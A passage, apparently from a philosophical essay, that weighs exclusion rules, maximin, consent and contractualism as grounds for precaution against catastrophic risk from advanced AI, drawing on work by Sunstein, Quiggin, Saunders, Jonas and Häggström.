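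A simple case shows how this can happen. A warehouse must meet demand with a probability of at least 95 percent, and demand is 10 units with a probability of 95 percent and 100 units otherwise. Without a forecast, the manager stocks 10 units and accepts the occasional shortage. With a perfect forecast, the manager would have to stock 100 units whenever demand was going to be high, which would raise the average stock to 14.5 units. A forecast that detected two in five of the high-demand cases would raise it to only 11.8, because the manager could still stock 10 units the rest of the time and keep the risk of a shortage within the limit. Better forecasts raise the cost of stock here because they remove the uncertainty that had made shortages permissible.

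Blau's example started a long dispute. Charnes and Cooper rejected the supposed dilemma in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis*. In *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (1981), Hogan, Morris and Thompson called the method "seriously deficient" for modelling decisions. Charnes and Cooper replied that their critics' example contained an error.

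*On the “Bayesability” of chance-constrained programming problems* (LaValle, 1986) contains the most useful result for exclusion rules. LaValle proved that, with finitely many options, no utility function can reproduce the method's choices at every level of the limit if the best option without the limit might miss the target. Option B meets this condition. R. Jagannathan had described a utility function under which information never has a negative value, but LaValle pointed out in *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”* (1987) that maximising it is a different problem from the original one, so it doesn't refute Blau. Jagannathan disputed LaValle's reasoning with a counterexample in *Response* (1987). The losses in the test and warehouse examples follow from simple arithmetic, so they don't depend on who was right.

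One solution is to let the agent ignore the test. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026), which studies a similar problem for people who have only a range of probabilities, finds that information never has negative value if they can choose policies that ignore the signal. In the example, the agent could commit in advance to choosing B whatever the test showed. That plan has a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, which is within the limit. But if the result were bad, the agent would have to go ahead with an option known to carry twice the permitted risk. An AI company that did this with a dangerous system could not credibly claim to be respecting a limit.

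A better solution is to exclude B until someone has tested it. An agent that skipped the test would then have to choose C, worth 20, so taking the test would raise expected utility by about 50 instead of lowering it by 19. Häggström thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a system, and such a rule would have this effect. But the developer must not be able to choose the test or stop it early, because a company with one good result would again have a reason not to look for a second.

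## The argument from ignorance and unreliable judgement

A limit on the probability of catastrophe is only useful if someone can estimate that probability. Many defenders of precaution think that nobody knows enough about a new technology to do so, or that the people making the estimate have too much at stake to judge well. Either claim would be a serious problem for anyone who wants to maximise expected utility, but it is less obvious that either supports an exclusion rule.

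### Rawls's conditions for maximin

The best-known argument from ignorance comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to choose principles for a just society. Rawls called maximin an unusual rule and defended it only for situations in which the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin secures, and could hardly accept some of the outcomes that the rejected options might bring.

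The philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned these features into conditions for environmental precaution in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), and added a fourth, that the threats be realistic. In one of Gardiner's examples, a person who chooses option A either receives $100 or is shot, and a person who chooses option B receives either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea how likely these outcomes are should choose B, because an extra $50 matters little compared with the danger of being shot. If the person knew that A was almost certain to pay $100, A might be the better choice. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance.

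Under these conditions, zero tolerance and maximin lead to much the same choices. The rejected options have unacceptable outcomes, so zero tolerance excludes them, and it matters little which of the remaining options the person chooses. Rawls's conditions therefore support the exclusion step as strongly as they support maximin. But they don't support a probability threshold, because applying one requires some idea of the probabilities.

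Economists objected that maximin makes sense only for someone with infinite risk aversion. Such a person would turn down great wealth to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of a terrible outcome. Cass Sunstein, who had called strong precautionary principles paralysing, has more recently defended maximin against this objection. The objection depends on knowing the probability of the terrible outcome, but maximin is meant for cases where the chooser doesn't know it. Sunstein concedes that the objection has some force when people know roughly what the probability is and it is small, say between 0.02 and 0.05 percent.

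*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim to have captured people's intuitions about precaution. It argues that a handful of practices from navigation capture them better, and that nobody can rank these practices by strength. This is a good reason to doubt that all precaution follows one rule, but it does not settle whether maximin is right when Gardiner's four conditions hold.

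### Whether advanced AI meets the conditions

Human extinction is unacceptable on almost any view. But maximin supports restraint only if its worst case is better than that of continuing AI development. If halting development left humanity exposed to extinction from some other cause, the worst cases would be equally bad and maximin would not support one option over the other.

Reliable probabilities also seem to be missing. Sunstein asks whether the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent, and doubts that anyone has a basis for answering. Some economists, following Savage, reply that people's choices always reveal probabilities, whether or not people can state them. The philosopher Jon Elster answered that a political scientist could be pressed to give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but that nobody would think of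 acting on the number.

The requirement that threats be realistic fits awkwardly with the argument from ignorance, because calling a threat unrealistic sounds like calling it improbable. The bioethicist David Resnik separates plausibility from probability. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he counts a threat as plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, based for example on analogy, precedent or explanatory power. On this test, someone who fears an AI catastrophe must explain how it could happen but need not say how likely it is. The test may admit too many threats, since Resnik allows that a threat can be plausible even if we think it almost impossible.

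The most disputed condition is that people care "very little" about gains above the status quo. Gardiner thought that climate change met this condition because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein disagrees, since following maximin would mean much higher energy prices and probably more unemployment and poverty. He adds that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. A patient whose only hope is a drug that AI might discover would care a great deal about such gains.

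A defender could reply that precaution usually means delay, so people go without the benefits only while they wait. This is reasonable for a delay of a few months, but a halt of several decades would deprive many people now alive of the benefits altogether.

The economist Jonathan Aldred has a more ambitious reply. He reads the condition as a claim about incommensurability, on which the gains may be large but are not of a kind that could make up for the catastrophe. *Climate change uncertainty, irreversibility and the precautionary principle* (Aldred 2012) interprets irreversible harm in the same way. Without qualification, this reading would give avoiding catastrophe lexical priority and bring back the problem of the particle collider, where a minute risk outweighed any benefit. But *Justifying precautionary policies* (Aldred 2013) argues that the greater the uncertainty, the less incommensurability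 is needed to justify precaution, and that greater incommensurability likewise reduces the uncertainty needed.

Aldred's principle is an improvement because a risk that people know to be tiny involves little uncertainty, and so would justify precaution only if it involved a great deal of incommensurability. But nobody has a scale for either quantity, so two people could accept the principle and still disagree about whether AI involves enough of both.

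### Comparing worst cases with lost gains

Rawls's conditions require that the gains given up to avoid the worst case be negligible. Sunstein points out that this makes the argument trivial, since anyone would pay $1 to remove a possible catastrophe, but that the argument no longer applies if the gains are large. He therefore relaxes the condition and asks how much worse one option's worst case is than the other's, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. People can often answer both questions roughly without any probabilities.

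Suppose one option yields between −5 and 10 and another yields between −6 and 15. Maximin selects the first. Sunstein thinks this is sensible only if the difference between −5 and −6 matters a great deal, as it would if it were the difference between life and death. In that case, a catastrophe line lies between the two numbers. If the difference is minor, the second option may be better because its best case is higher.

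The same comparison limits what Sunstein calls the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, which supports strong measures against potentially catastrophic risks even when regulators can't assign probabilities to them. A society might face 20 possible catastrophes of unknown probability and 20 lesser but still very bad hazards, some of them 90 percent likely. If removing each possible catastrophe is expensive, a society that follows maximin may have no money left to deal with the likely hazards.

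Sunstein finds some indirect support for a compromise in experiments by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, who asked people to choose principles for distributing income. Most preferred to maximise the average while guaranteeing everyone a minimum, rather than only maximise the average or do the best for the worst off. An exclusion rule has the same structure, with the catastrophe line as the minimum. The analogy is loose, because a government can guarantee a minimum income, but often no available option is certain to avoid catastrophe.

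Sunstein concludes that strong protective measures on AI are reasonable when the probability of catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He adds that regulators should also consider the best cases, which "may promise miracles". His position is weaker than a rule that excludes catastrophic options, because a large enough gain can still count against precaution.

### Possibilities that models leave out

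So far the argument has assumed that people know what could go wrong and lack only the probabilities. In *The precautionary principle and the theory of choice under uncertainty*, the economist John Quiggin (2004) starts instead from the possibilities that nobody has listed. His "incompleteness hypothesis" is that every formal model of a decision omits something relevant, that the omissions generally make its estimates too optimistic, and that the errors are larger when people understand the problem less well. If so, someone who simply picks the option with the highest estimate will favour poorly understood options.

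Quiggin supports this by comparing simple models with more general ones. An analyst who uses only the most likely projection leaves out unlikely disasters, which an expected value calculation would include. Expected value doesn't account for losses of money hurting more when one has less of it, but expected utility does. Expected utility calculated from a single set of probabilities leaves out doubts about those probabilities. In each case, the more general model tends to make risky options look worse.

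The clearest example is a 1974 study of nuclear safety for the US government, known as the Rasmussen report. Its analysts traced the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident and put the chance of a core meltdown at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down. The analysts had considered that general form of accident, but not the actual chain of problems, which included operators' mistakes. The economist William Nordhaus then used the industry's overall record to estimate a rate of about 2,000 fatal accidents per million reactor-years, compared with the report's figure of 32.

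That is an error by a factor of about sixty. If estimates of catastrophic risk from AI were wrong by the same factor, a regulator willing to accept a true risk of 1 percent would have to set the limit on *estimated* risk at about 0.016 percent. Quiggin makes a similar comparison with engineers, who calculate the best trade-off between cost and the risk of failure and then add a substantial safety margin. One industry's error isn't enough to determine the size of the margin for AI, but it shows why a limit on estimated risk should be stricter than the risk people are willing to bear.

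Quiggin thinks this justifies putting some burden of proof on those who want to innovate, though not proof beyond reasonable doubt. He doesn't think it justifies maximin, which would make sense only if nature were a malevolent opponent. Even the weaker conclusion assumes that people understand the consequences of innovation less well than those of the status quo. With climate change, it is unclear which option is the innovation, since restricting emissions is new for the users of fossil fuels and doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere is new for the climate. Releasing a more capable AI system looks like the innovation, but a worldwide halt to AI development would also be unprecedented.

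### Excluding options that are open to surprise

Quiggin and Simon Grant later turned this idea into a formal exclusion rule. In *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, Grant and Quiggin (2012) describe a decision-maker who knows there may be hazards nobody has thought of. The strong form of their rule excludes any strategy open to unfavourable surprises, provided some secure option exists. The decision-maker then maximises expected utility among the remaining strategies.

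This example illustrates their model with invented numbers. A project would bring a benefit of 10, and the regulator knows that the project has a 20 percent chance of causing damage worth 20, so it values the project at 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 6. Unknown to the regulator, there is a 30 percent chance that the project is of a more dangerous type, whose damage would be 200 instead of 20. A study costing 1 would reveal the type.

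| Policy | Value the regulator expects | True expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Approve without a study | 6 | −4.8 |
| Reject without a study | 0 | 0 |
| Study, then approve unless the project is the dangerous type | 5 | 3.2 |

A regulator who simply maximises expected utility approves the project without a study, which is the worst of the three policies. The strong form of the rule leads the regulator to reject the project. It excludes even the study, because a bad finding would leave the regulator 1 worse off than doing nothing. Grant and Quiggin think this is too conservative. Their modified form allows a strategy that includes a fallback, which is a way of backing out at a known loss smaller than the gain expected if no surprise occurs. They prove that the modified form does better than the strong form if approving without a study would do worse than the secure option and the probability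 of an unfavourable surprise is below one half.

Whether an AI developer has a fallback depends on how it releases a system. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but it can't recall a model once it has published the weights, the numbers that define it. Withdrawal is a fallback only if the company discovers the danger before the damage is done.

Grant and Quiggin also consider a company that receives the benefit and pays for the study while the public suffers any damage. If the regulator approves projects without a study, the company gets 10 and has no reason to commission one, because the findings could only lead to rejection. If the regulator rejects every unstudied project, the company can expect 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 if it commissions a study and nothing if it doesn't. This incentive to commission studies is another reason to exclude dangerous options until someone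 has tested them, even if the regulator doesn't know what the tests will find.

The argument from ignorance requires the regulator to know when to expect surprises. Grant and Quiggin think people can learn this from past decisions that went wrong for reasons nobody had considered. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson (2021) likewise observe that people seem to learn when they are likely to have overlooked something. Daniel Steel argues from history that regulators have repeatedly responded too late to environmental threats, whereas supposed cases of excessive precaution usually involved no measures or mild ones, such as a warning label on products containing saccharin (summarised in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). This supports the claim that mistakes have tended to be optimistic, at least in environmental regulation.

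Steele draws a more modest conclusion from the limits of formal analysis. She thinks precaution matters because it draws attention to parts of good decision-making that formal theory doesn't cover and people often neglect. Suppose a company compares releasing a system now, with an expected utility of 89, to never releasing it, with an expected utility of 10. Someone then points out that the company could first run a limited trial, with an expected utility of 95. The company can now choose the trial by maximising expected utility, without an exclusion rule.

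Many risky decisions probably do go wrong because nobody looked for a better option. But even a well-framed problem includes only the possibilities people have thought of. A decision-maker still needs something like Quiggin's margin or a fallback for the possibilities nobody has thought of.

### Binding the decision-maker in advance

Even a complete list of possibilities would be of little use to someone with poor judgement. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz described a woman, Ann, who receives a complicated investment offer late at night and must answer by midnight. She turns it down because she is too exhausted to trust her judgement, not because she has concluded that the investment is bad. Raz called her tiredness an exclusionary reason, a reason not to act on certain other reasons.

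Raz's reasons exclude considerations rather than options, but they can still justify an exclusion rule. A company that follows such a rule doesn't act on its own estimate of a system's benefits if the risk of catastrophe is over the limit. It can still use such estimates to choose among the permitted options. The company ignores the benefits of dangerous options because it is likely to misjudge them when the stakes are highest, and this rationale doesn't depend on catastrophes being infinitely bad.

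In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders applies this kind of argument to AI companies. Saunders worked at OpenAI for three years on preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most things a human can. Saunders argues that people who simply choose the action that seems best do not account for the ways in which their picture of the world is wrong or their thinking is corrupt. There were plausible arguments from consequences both for joining the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and for using the bombs on Japan. Saunders therefore looks for rules that would limit the damage if the person following them were wrong.

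Saunders recommends that people without a conflict of interest take part in any decision that risks disaster. The company and its safety staff could still take part, but Saunders thinks that people who have spent years making a system safe find it hard to think critically about how it might fail. A company racing its rivals should also write down in advance the conditions under which it would stop, such as having a large enough lead. Scientists who joined the Manhattan Project to prevent Hitler from getting the bomb first had reason to stop once that was no longer likely, but few did.

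Saunders also requires the benefits of a risky action to exceed its costs by a wide margin. A ratio of 1.1 is not enough, but a ratio of 10 might be if the people doing the calculation are confident that they haven't made a tenfold error. In the opening example, B has an expected gain of 0.99 × 100 = 99 and an expected loss of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. The ratio is 9.9, so a tenfold margin narrowly rules B out. If B's good outcome were worth 200, the ratio would be 19.8 and B would pass with the same chance of catastrophe. An exclusion rule with a limit of half a percent would reject B in both cases. Saunders would prefer a limit on risk that applied whatever the benefits, but fears that nobody will understand AI systems well enough to show that they meet one.

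The difference between these approaches came up when OpenAI was drafting its Preparedness Framework, a policy for measuring dangerous capabilities. According to Saunders, the first draft did not say whether the company would release a system it rated "Critical", the highest level of risk. A senior executive asked Saunders whether there might be situations in which one would want to release such a system. Saunders and several colleagues argued that the company should commit to not releasing one unless it could first reduce the risk, and OpenAI adopted that commitment. The chief executive still had the final decision on whether a system was safe enough, and could overrule the advisory group.

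Anyone can answer the executive's question by imagining an exception, but the company would also have to recognise a real one reliably. Suppose its leaders conclude 100 times that an exception is justified. They are right 95 times and gain 100 each time, but they are wrong 5 times and lose 10,000 each time. In total they gain 9,500 and lose 50,000, so a rule without exceptions is better even though the leaders are usually right. Allowing exceptions would be better only if the leaders were wrong less than about once in 100 times.

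This is a strong argument for a firm rule, but it is also an expected utility calculation of a policy instead of a single act. Saunders compares the approach to rule consequentialism, the view that people should follow the rules that would have the best consequences. Someone who accepts the argument can therefore follow an exclusion rule without rejecting any of the axioms as standards for an ideal reasoner.

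The argument also raises a problem for threshold rules, which depend on an estimate of the probability of catastrophe. A company that can't judge benefits impartially probably can't judge that probability impartially either. A company that wanted to release a system with a 2 percent risk under a 1 percent limit would only have to persuade itself that the risk was 0.9 percent. To restrain such a company, the rule needs an outside assessor or a trigger that is hard to reinterpret, such as the result of an agreed test.

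### Partial knowledge and the costs of pessimism

Critics of the argument from ignorance say that people are rarely as ignorant as the argument requires. Even Sunstein, who defends maximin, accepts that complete uncertainty is "pretty rare" in regulation. More often, people can at least give a range, which may be enough to make a decision. For example, a regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion is worth having even if the benefits are at the bottom of that range.

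The same method works for a risk of catastrophe. In the opening example, options B and C were equally good when B's chance of catastrophe was about 7.3 percent. If the experts' whole range lies below that figure, B is better on every estimate, and if the whole range lies above it, C is better. Ignorance of the exact probability affects the choice only when the range includes 7.3 percent. The method also requires a limit on how bad the outcome could be, an assumption that Martin Weitzman's work on extreme climate losses calls into question.

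People can still use the range when it includes the break-even point. In a model by the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, which Quiggin describes, a cautious person judges each option by the least favourable probabilities in the range. With a range of 1 to 10 percent, this person chooses C, the same option as under Stewart's two-step rule. In *Policy evaluation under severe uncertainty*, Voorhoeve (2021) defends an approach for cases such as climate change and new pandemics that combines a broadly similar aversion to uncertainty with a concern for equality. These approaches allow for caution about uncertain probabilities without removing any option from the list.

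A cruder response to ignorance is to treat all the possibilities as equally likely. Sunstein rejects this as arbitrary, since having no reason to think one outcome more likely is not a reason to think them equally likely. The probabilities also depend on how one divides the possibilities. If the possible results of releasing an AI system are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", each gets a probability of 50 percent. Dividing "no catastrophe" into "large benefits" and "small benefits" reduces the probability given to catastrophe to a third.

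*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that the precautionary principle is better based on avoiding risk than on an aversion to unknown probabilities. This view has some merit. A 10 percent chance of extinction would be no more acceptable if everyone knew the figure was exactly 10 percent, but an argument based only on ignorance would no longer apply.

Pessimism can also distort decisions. Some defenders of precaution would give more weight to evidence of harm than to equally good evidence of safety, an idea with roots in Hans Jonas's "heuristic of fear". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the bioethicists John Harris and Søren Holm objected that people who discount evidence in only one direction will form false beliefs about the world, which may eventually do more harm than good. For example, an AI developer that always believed the most alarming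 interpretation of a test could spend its safety budget on imaginary dangers and neglect real ones.

One answer is to build caution into the rules for action rather than into beliefs about the risk. Toxicologists typically set a limit for humans by dividing a dose that seems acceptable in animals by 100, and they can do this without believing that humans are 100 times more sensitive. An AI regulator could likewise ask for unbiased estimates of risk and then set a limit well below the risk it was willing to accept. The margin must be applied only once. If the engineers, the company and the regulator each multiplied the estimated risk by ten, the final figure would be a thousand times the original, and a regulator who didn't know this could ban a system that was much safer than the limit required.

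## The moral case against staking everyone's lives

Ann, the tired investor in Raz's example, could lose only her own money, but a company that releases a dangerous AI system also risks the lives of people who had no say in the decision. Several philosophers think this is wrong even if the company has good judgement and knows the odds. A climber may accept a 1 percent chance of dying on a mountain, but may not force strangers to take that risk. If these philosophers are right, decision-makers owe it to other people to exclude some options, and better estimates of the risk would not remove that obligation.

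### Jonas on wagering humanity

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas made the most uncompromising argument in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He thought technology had given people power over the whole planet and the distant future, but not the ability to predict what that power would do. He concluded that nobody may ever stake "the existence or essence of man as a whole" (quoted in *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, Claremont Review of Books).

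Bertrand (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, traces this rule to Jonas's view of life. Every organism works to keep itself alive, and Jonas took this as a sign that life is good in itself. Humans can choose whether to preserve life, so they have a duty to preserve it and themselves. According to the journal Philosophy World Democracy, Jonas argued that anyone who has responsibilities must make sure that there will be others who can have them. He did not appeal to the rights of future people, who can neither claim anything nor give anything back. On his view, the rule applies whenever extinction is possible, however unlikely it is.

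Jonas's preference for pessimistic forecasts follows from the same concern. If one credible forecast predicted prosperity and another predicted extinction, he would act on the second, even if the evidence for the first were equally good. Critics said that this "heuristic of fear" distorts people's beliefs. Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, reads it as advice about what to do, not what to believe. In Rendall's example, a doctor can treat moderate acne with either of two drugs. One will relieve the acne, and the other has a 90 percent chance of curing it and a 10 percent chance of killing the patient. The doctor can correctly believe that the second drug would probably work better and still prescribe the first.

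An expected utility maximiser would prescribe the same thing, though. The two approaches differ when the chance of disaster is minute, and in those cases Jonas's position depends on his account of why humanity must exist. Bertrand finds that account weak, because Jonas wanted to base it on reason without religion but never established that this was possible. The rule is also broad. It protects humanity's "essence" as well as its existence, and Jonas counted even nuclear reactors among the apocalyptic threats. Someone could argue that letting machines make most decisions would destroy humanity's essence even if everyone survived and prospered.

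Rendall instead defends the rule on practical grounds, arguing that the loss of humanity would be finite but enormous, and that people will get the best results by ruling these gambles out because they can't do a full calculation every time such a threat arises. Rendall would apply the rule only to a few threats, such as climate change and nuclear war, where there is good reason to think one option is more dangerous than the other. This is much easier to defend than Jonas's metaphysics. But it makes the prohibition, like maxipok, a shortcut to maximising expected value, so people should set it aside when it clearly leads to a worse result.

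### Davis's advice to gamblers

Davis (2012), in *Three Nuclear Disasters and a Hurricane*, reached a similar rule from engineering. In March 2011 a 15-metre tsunami flooded the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, whose seawall could stop waves of up to 5.7 metres. Engineers generally evaluate a risk by multiplying the harm by its probability. Davis thinks this works reasonably well for small harms but not for intolerable ones, such as the destruction of the Earth. Under this rule, if society "at its rational best" would not accept a harm in exchange for any plausible benefit, planners should, all else equal, rule out any design that risks it, however small the probability.

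This principle is meant for cases where people know the probabilities, unlike the argument from ignorance. In *Six Approaches to Making Ethical Decisions in Cases of Uncertainty and Risk*, Green combines it with Jonas's ban and calls the result the "Gambler's Principle". Green notes that it applies only to the very worst harms; ordinary accidents fall under other standards.

The argument is weakest where it moves from refusing a harm to refusing any chance of it. Most parents would not accept their child's death in exchange for anything, but they drive their children to the swimming pool, which carries a tiny chance of killing them. Someone who accepts the continuity axiom will say that a small enough chance of a larger harm can be acceptable too. Davis presents the principle as a reflection that invites further investigation and does not claim to have proved it.

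Davis also admits that the comparison with gambling may be unfair, because a gambler can go to the theatre instead, but a country needs electricity. Most nuclear plants, perhaps all, violate the principle, but fossil fuels could together make the world too hot to live in, and dams can fail. When China's Banqiao dam collapsed in 1975, the flood itself appears to have killed 26,000 people or more, and the disease and famine that followed about 145,000 others. When every option is dangerous, people can only minimise the risk of disaster. The lexical utility model also requires this, so Davis's principle has the same problem with tiny differences in risk.

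### A right not to be put at risk

Jonas and Davis are concerned with how much is at stake, while other philosophers are more concerned with who puts whom at risk. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sven Ove Hansson, who devised the case of the dying lake, criticises standard risk analysis for adding up costs and benefits without considering who has them or whether people took the risk willingly. A factory that poisons one neighbour may easily pass such an analysis if it gives a million people cheaper goods. Hansson therefore starts from each person's right not to be exposed to risk by others.

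Taken strictly, a right not to be put at risk by others would forbid almost everything. Driving to work puts pedestrians at risk, and boarding a bus with a cough puts the other passengers at risk. Hansson therefore lets other considerations override the right. He holds that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but each of them gains from being able to drive.

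Advanced AI fits this pattern badly. A few companies put eight billion people at risk, most of whom impose no comparable risk in return. But the companies could try to meet Hansson's condition by sharing the benefits, for instance by supplying new medicines to poor countries at cost. If everyone then gained enough to make the risk worth taking, Hansson's right would no longer forbid it, although the chance of catastrophe would be the same as before. The right restricts how people may distribute risks and benefits, but it doesn't set a level of risk that no benefit could justify.

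Simon Caney's argument about climate change comes closer to zero tolerance. He holds that human rights are too fundamental to discount. If one policy could plausibly lead to violations of those rights and another could not, people must choose the second, however unlikely the violations are. Rich countries can cut their emissions without losing their own rights, whereas continuing to pollute mainly endangers poor people for the benefit of the rich. This strict exclusion applies only when some alternative poses no plausible threat to anyone's rights. A ban on AI may not qualify, because patients could die for lack of drugs that AI could have discovered.

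Catriona McKinnon bases the case for precaution against climate catastrophe on justice. A society that takes costly precautions may find that it has wasted its money, while one that takes none may make the Earth barely habitable. McKinnon thinks that justice requires making the worst-off people as well off as possible, in later generations as well as this one. The society must therefore risk wasting the money, even if nobody can say how probable the catastrophe is. McKinnon also argues, without relying on this view of justice, that it is wrong to impose conditions on future generations that people today could not accept themselves and that would make justice impossible. Both arguments fit a ruined climate or a permanent AI dictatorship better than they fit extinction, because extinction would leave no later generations to suffer.

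### Reasonable rejection, before and after the outcome

Contractualism offers another test of whether a risk wrongs people. In T. M. Scanlon's version, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), people must act on principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To test a principle, a contractualist compares the strongest complaint any one person has against it with the strongest complaint any one person has against the alternatives. Small complaints from many people don't add up to outweigh one person's large complaint.

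With risks, the answer depends on when one assesses the complaints. Suppose a power station gives a million people slightly cheaper electricity but exposes each of them to an independent one-in-a-million chance of dying. Before anyone knows the outcome, each person has only a weak complaint, which the cheaper electricity might outweigh. But there is a 63 percent chance that at least one person will die, and that person's complaint will be far stronger than anyone's interest in a lower bill. Assessing complaints after the outcome would therefore rule out the power station, along with most roads and any vaccine that has rare but fatal side effects. Johann Frick and some other contractualists prefer to assess them beforehand, but this can make it too easy to justify endangering crowds, as in Huemer's case of the ten cities, where each resident had only a 10 percent chance of dying.

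This debate has rarely been connected to the one about precaution, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. For human extinction, it matters less than usual whether complaints are assessed before or after the outcome, because either everyone dies or nobody does. If the chance of extinction is 1 percent, there is a 99 percent chance that nobody will have a complaint afterwards. A contractualist who treated the mere possibility of such a complaint as decisive would forbid almost everything. If they instead discounted it by its probability, each person would be left with a complaint against a 1 percent chance of death, which is the same complaint they had beforehand.

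The strongest complaint may come from people who would miss out on a cure if the system were banned. Suppose a healthy person has 40 years left to live and a patient has one. Releasing an AI system with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone immediately would reduce the healthy person's life expectancy by 0.4 years. If the system also had a 20 percent chance of finding a cure that gave the patient 20 more years, its release would raise the patient's life expectancy by almost 4 years. The patient's complaint against a ban would then be about ten times as strong as the healthy person's complaint against release. The healthy person's complaint would be stronger only if the chance of extinction were above about 9 percent.

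A contractualist could reply that extinction would also destroy each person's family and everything they had worked for, or that a complaint about being killed is stronger than one about not being saved. These replies are reasonable, but they only strengthen the complaints on one side of the comparison. Because contractualists don't add complaints together, it makes little difference to them whether the catastrophe would kill eight billion people or one. Contractualism is therefore a poor basis for an exclusion rule meant to single out extinction.

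### Häggström's argument from consent

Häggström applies the moral argument to AI with an analogy. A passenger is in a taxi with two close relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was deciding whether to release GPT-5.

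The cases differ in three ways. The passenger knows the probability of a crash, but nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from a new AI system. The possible benefits and losses are vastly greater with AI. And the driver asked for permission, whereas Altman had asked hardly any of the eight billion people whose lives he might be risking. Häggström thinks all three differences give Altman an even stronger duty of restraint than the driver has.

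The second difference doesn't clearly point that way, because larger benefits should count in favour of release. The taxi jump is also a very bad bet. For someone with 40 years left to live, a 1 percent chance of death shortens expected life by almost five months, about 42,000 times the five minutes saved. An expected utility maximiser would refuse too, so the case doesn't support the idea that some risks are wrong whatever the benefit. The difference in consent is more important. If one passenger were having a heart attack and the hospital were across the bridge, the jump might be worth the risk, but the driver would still have to ask the passengers.

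Doctors need each patient's informed consent. Häggström doubts that this standard suits technologies that affect everyone. If every person has to agree, a single refusal is enough to stop a project, and technological progress, which has created so much wealth, would stop. With a lower standard, some people would face the risk without having agreed to it. Hansson thinks it would be inappropriate to call this informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

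Häggström therefore turns to democratic consent. This would require elections in which the risk from AI was a central issue and voters were well informed about it, and neither condition holds now. He thinks AI companies need such consent even if their plans succeed, because success would transform the labour market and the rest of society. His later essay *Full speed ahead!* calls for the consent of "a solid majority of the world's population" before anyone builds superintelligence.

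Democratic consent is more practical than a universal veto, but it protects people much less. If 60 percent of voters agreed to release a system, the release would still endanger the other 40 percent against their will, and children and future generations would have no vote. Democratic consent also doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable, since voters could approve a system with a 5 percent chance of killing everyone or reject a harmless one. The argument from consent does support a different kind of strict rule, which excludes dangerous systems until the public has agreed to them. Anyone who accepts this rule should oppose an unauthorised release even if they think the risk is worth taking.

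### People who would die without the technology

Refusing a risk can also lead to deaths. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, since everyone now alive will eventually die without superintelligence. Green describes a general version of this idea, the proactionary principle, which holds that the present situation is so bad that people should take other risks to escape it.

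A defender of exclusion can reply that killing people is worse than failing to save them. A surgeon, for example, may not kill one healthy person to provide organs for five patients. Steel objected to using this distinction in regulation, because a regulation is a government's own act. But a company that decides not to release a system isn't killing anyone who has cancer. The distinction therefore gives companies a good reason to put extra weight on the deaths they might cause, as Barrington's model of moral constraints does, but it doesn't justify zero tolerance. Most people think an ambulance driver may speed to hospital, even though this puts pedestrians at some risk, if the risk is small and the patient's need is great.

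Surgery also requires the patient's consent. A dying patient may accept a 5 percent chance of death on the operating table, but that patient's consent doesn't entitle the surgeon to operate on everyone else in town. Häggström suspects that most people would refuse even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000.

But sick people have not consented to a ban either. If a healthy majority votes to wait 30 years, some patients will die because of a decision they opposed. Medical ethics avoids this problem by treating non-intervention as the default, so a surgeon needs permission to operate but not to refrain. This is sensible when people can live tolerably well without the operation. It is much less convincing to someone with a fatal illness, who could fairly ask for the shortest delay that would make the system safe enough.

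Concern for future people can count both for and against developing advanced AI. Extinction would prevent them from existing. This is wrong on Jonas's theory, but it is hard to explain how it wrongs anyone on theories based on rights or consent. Not developing advanced AI may endanger future people too. According to Rendall, the Stern Review, a 2006 report for the British government on the economics of climate change, put the chance of human extinction at 10 percent per century. If that figure were right, and advanced AI carried a one-time 2 percent risk of extinction but immediately removed all other extinction risks, humanity would have a 98 percent chance of surviving the century with AI and a 90 percent chance without it.

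Jonas's ban can't settle this choice, because both options put humanity's existence at stake. Jonas allowed a leader to stake everything to avert the greatest evil, as in a desperate war, but never to gain the greatest good, and he put technological progress in the second category. Someone who believes, like Aaronson, that AI might save humanity from other dangers could claim the exception, but they would need good evidence that AI would remove those dangers and not add to them.

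### The price of precaution

If caution has downsides, its defenders need to say how much is too much. The philosopher Christian Munthe calls these downsides the "price of precaution". They include the time and money spent on research, any new dangers the precautions create, and benefits lost or delayed.

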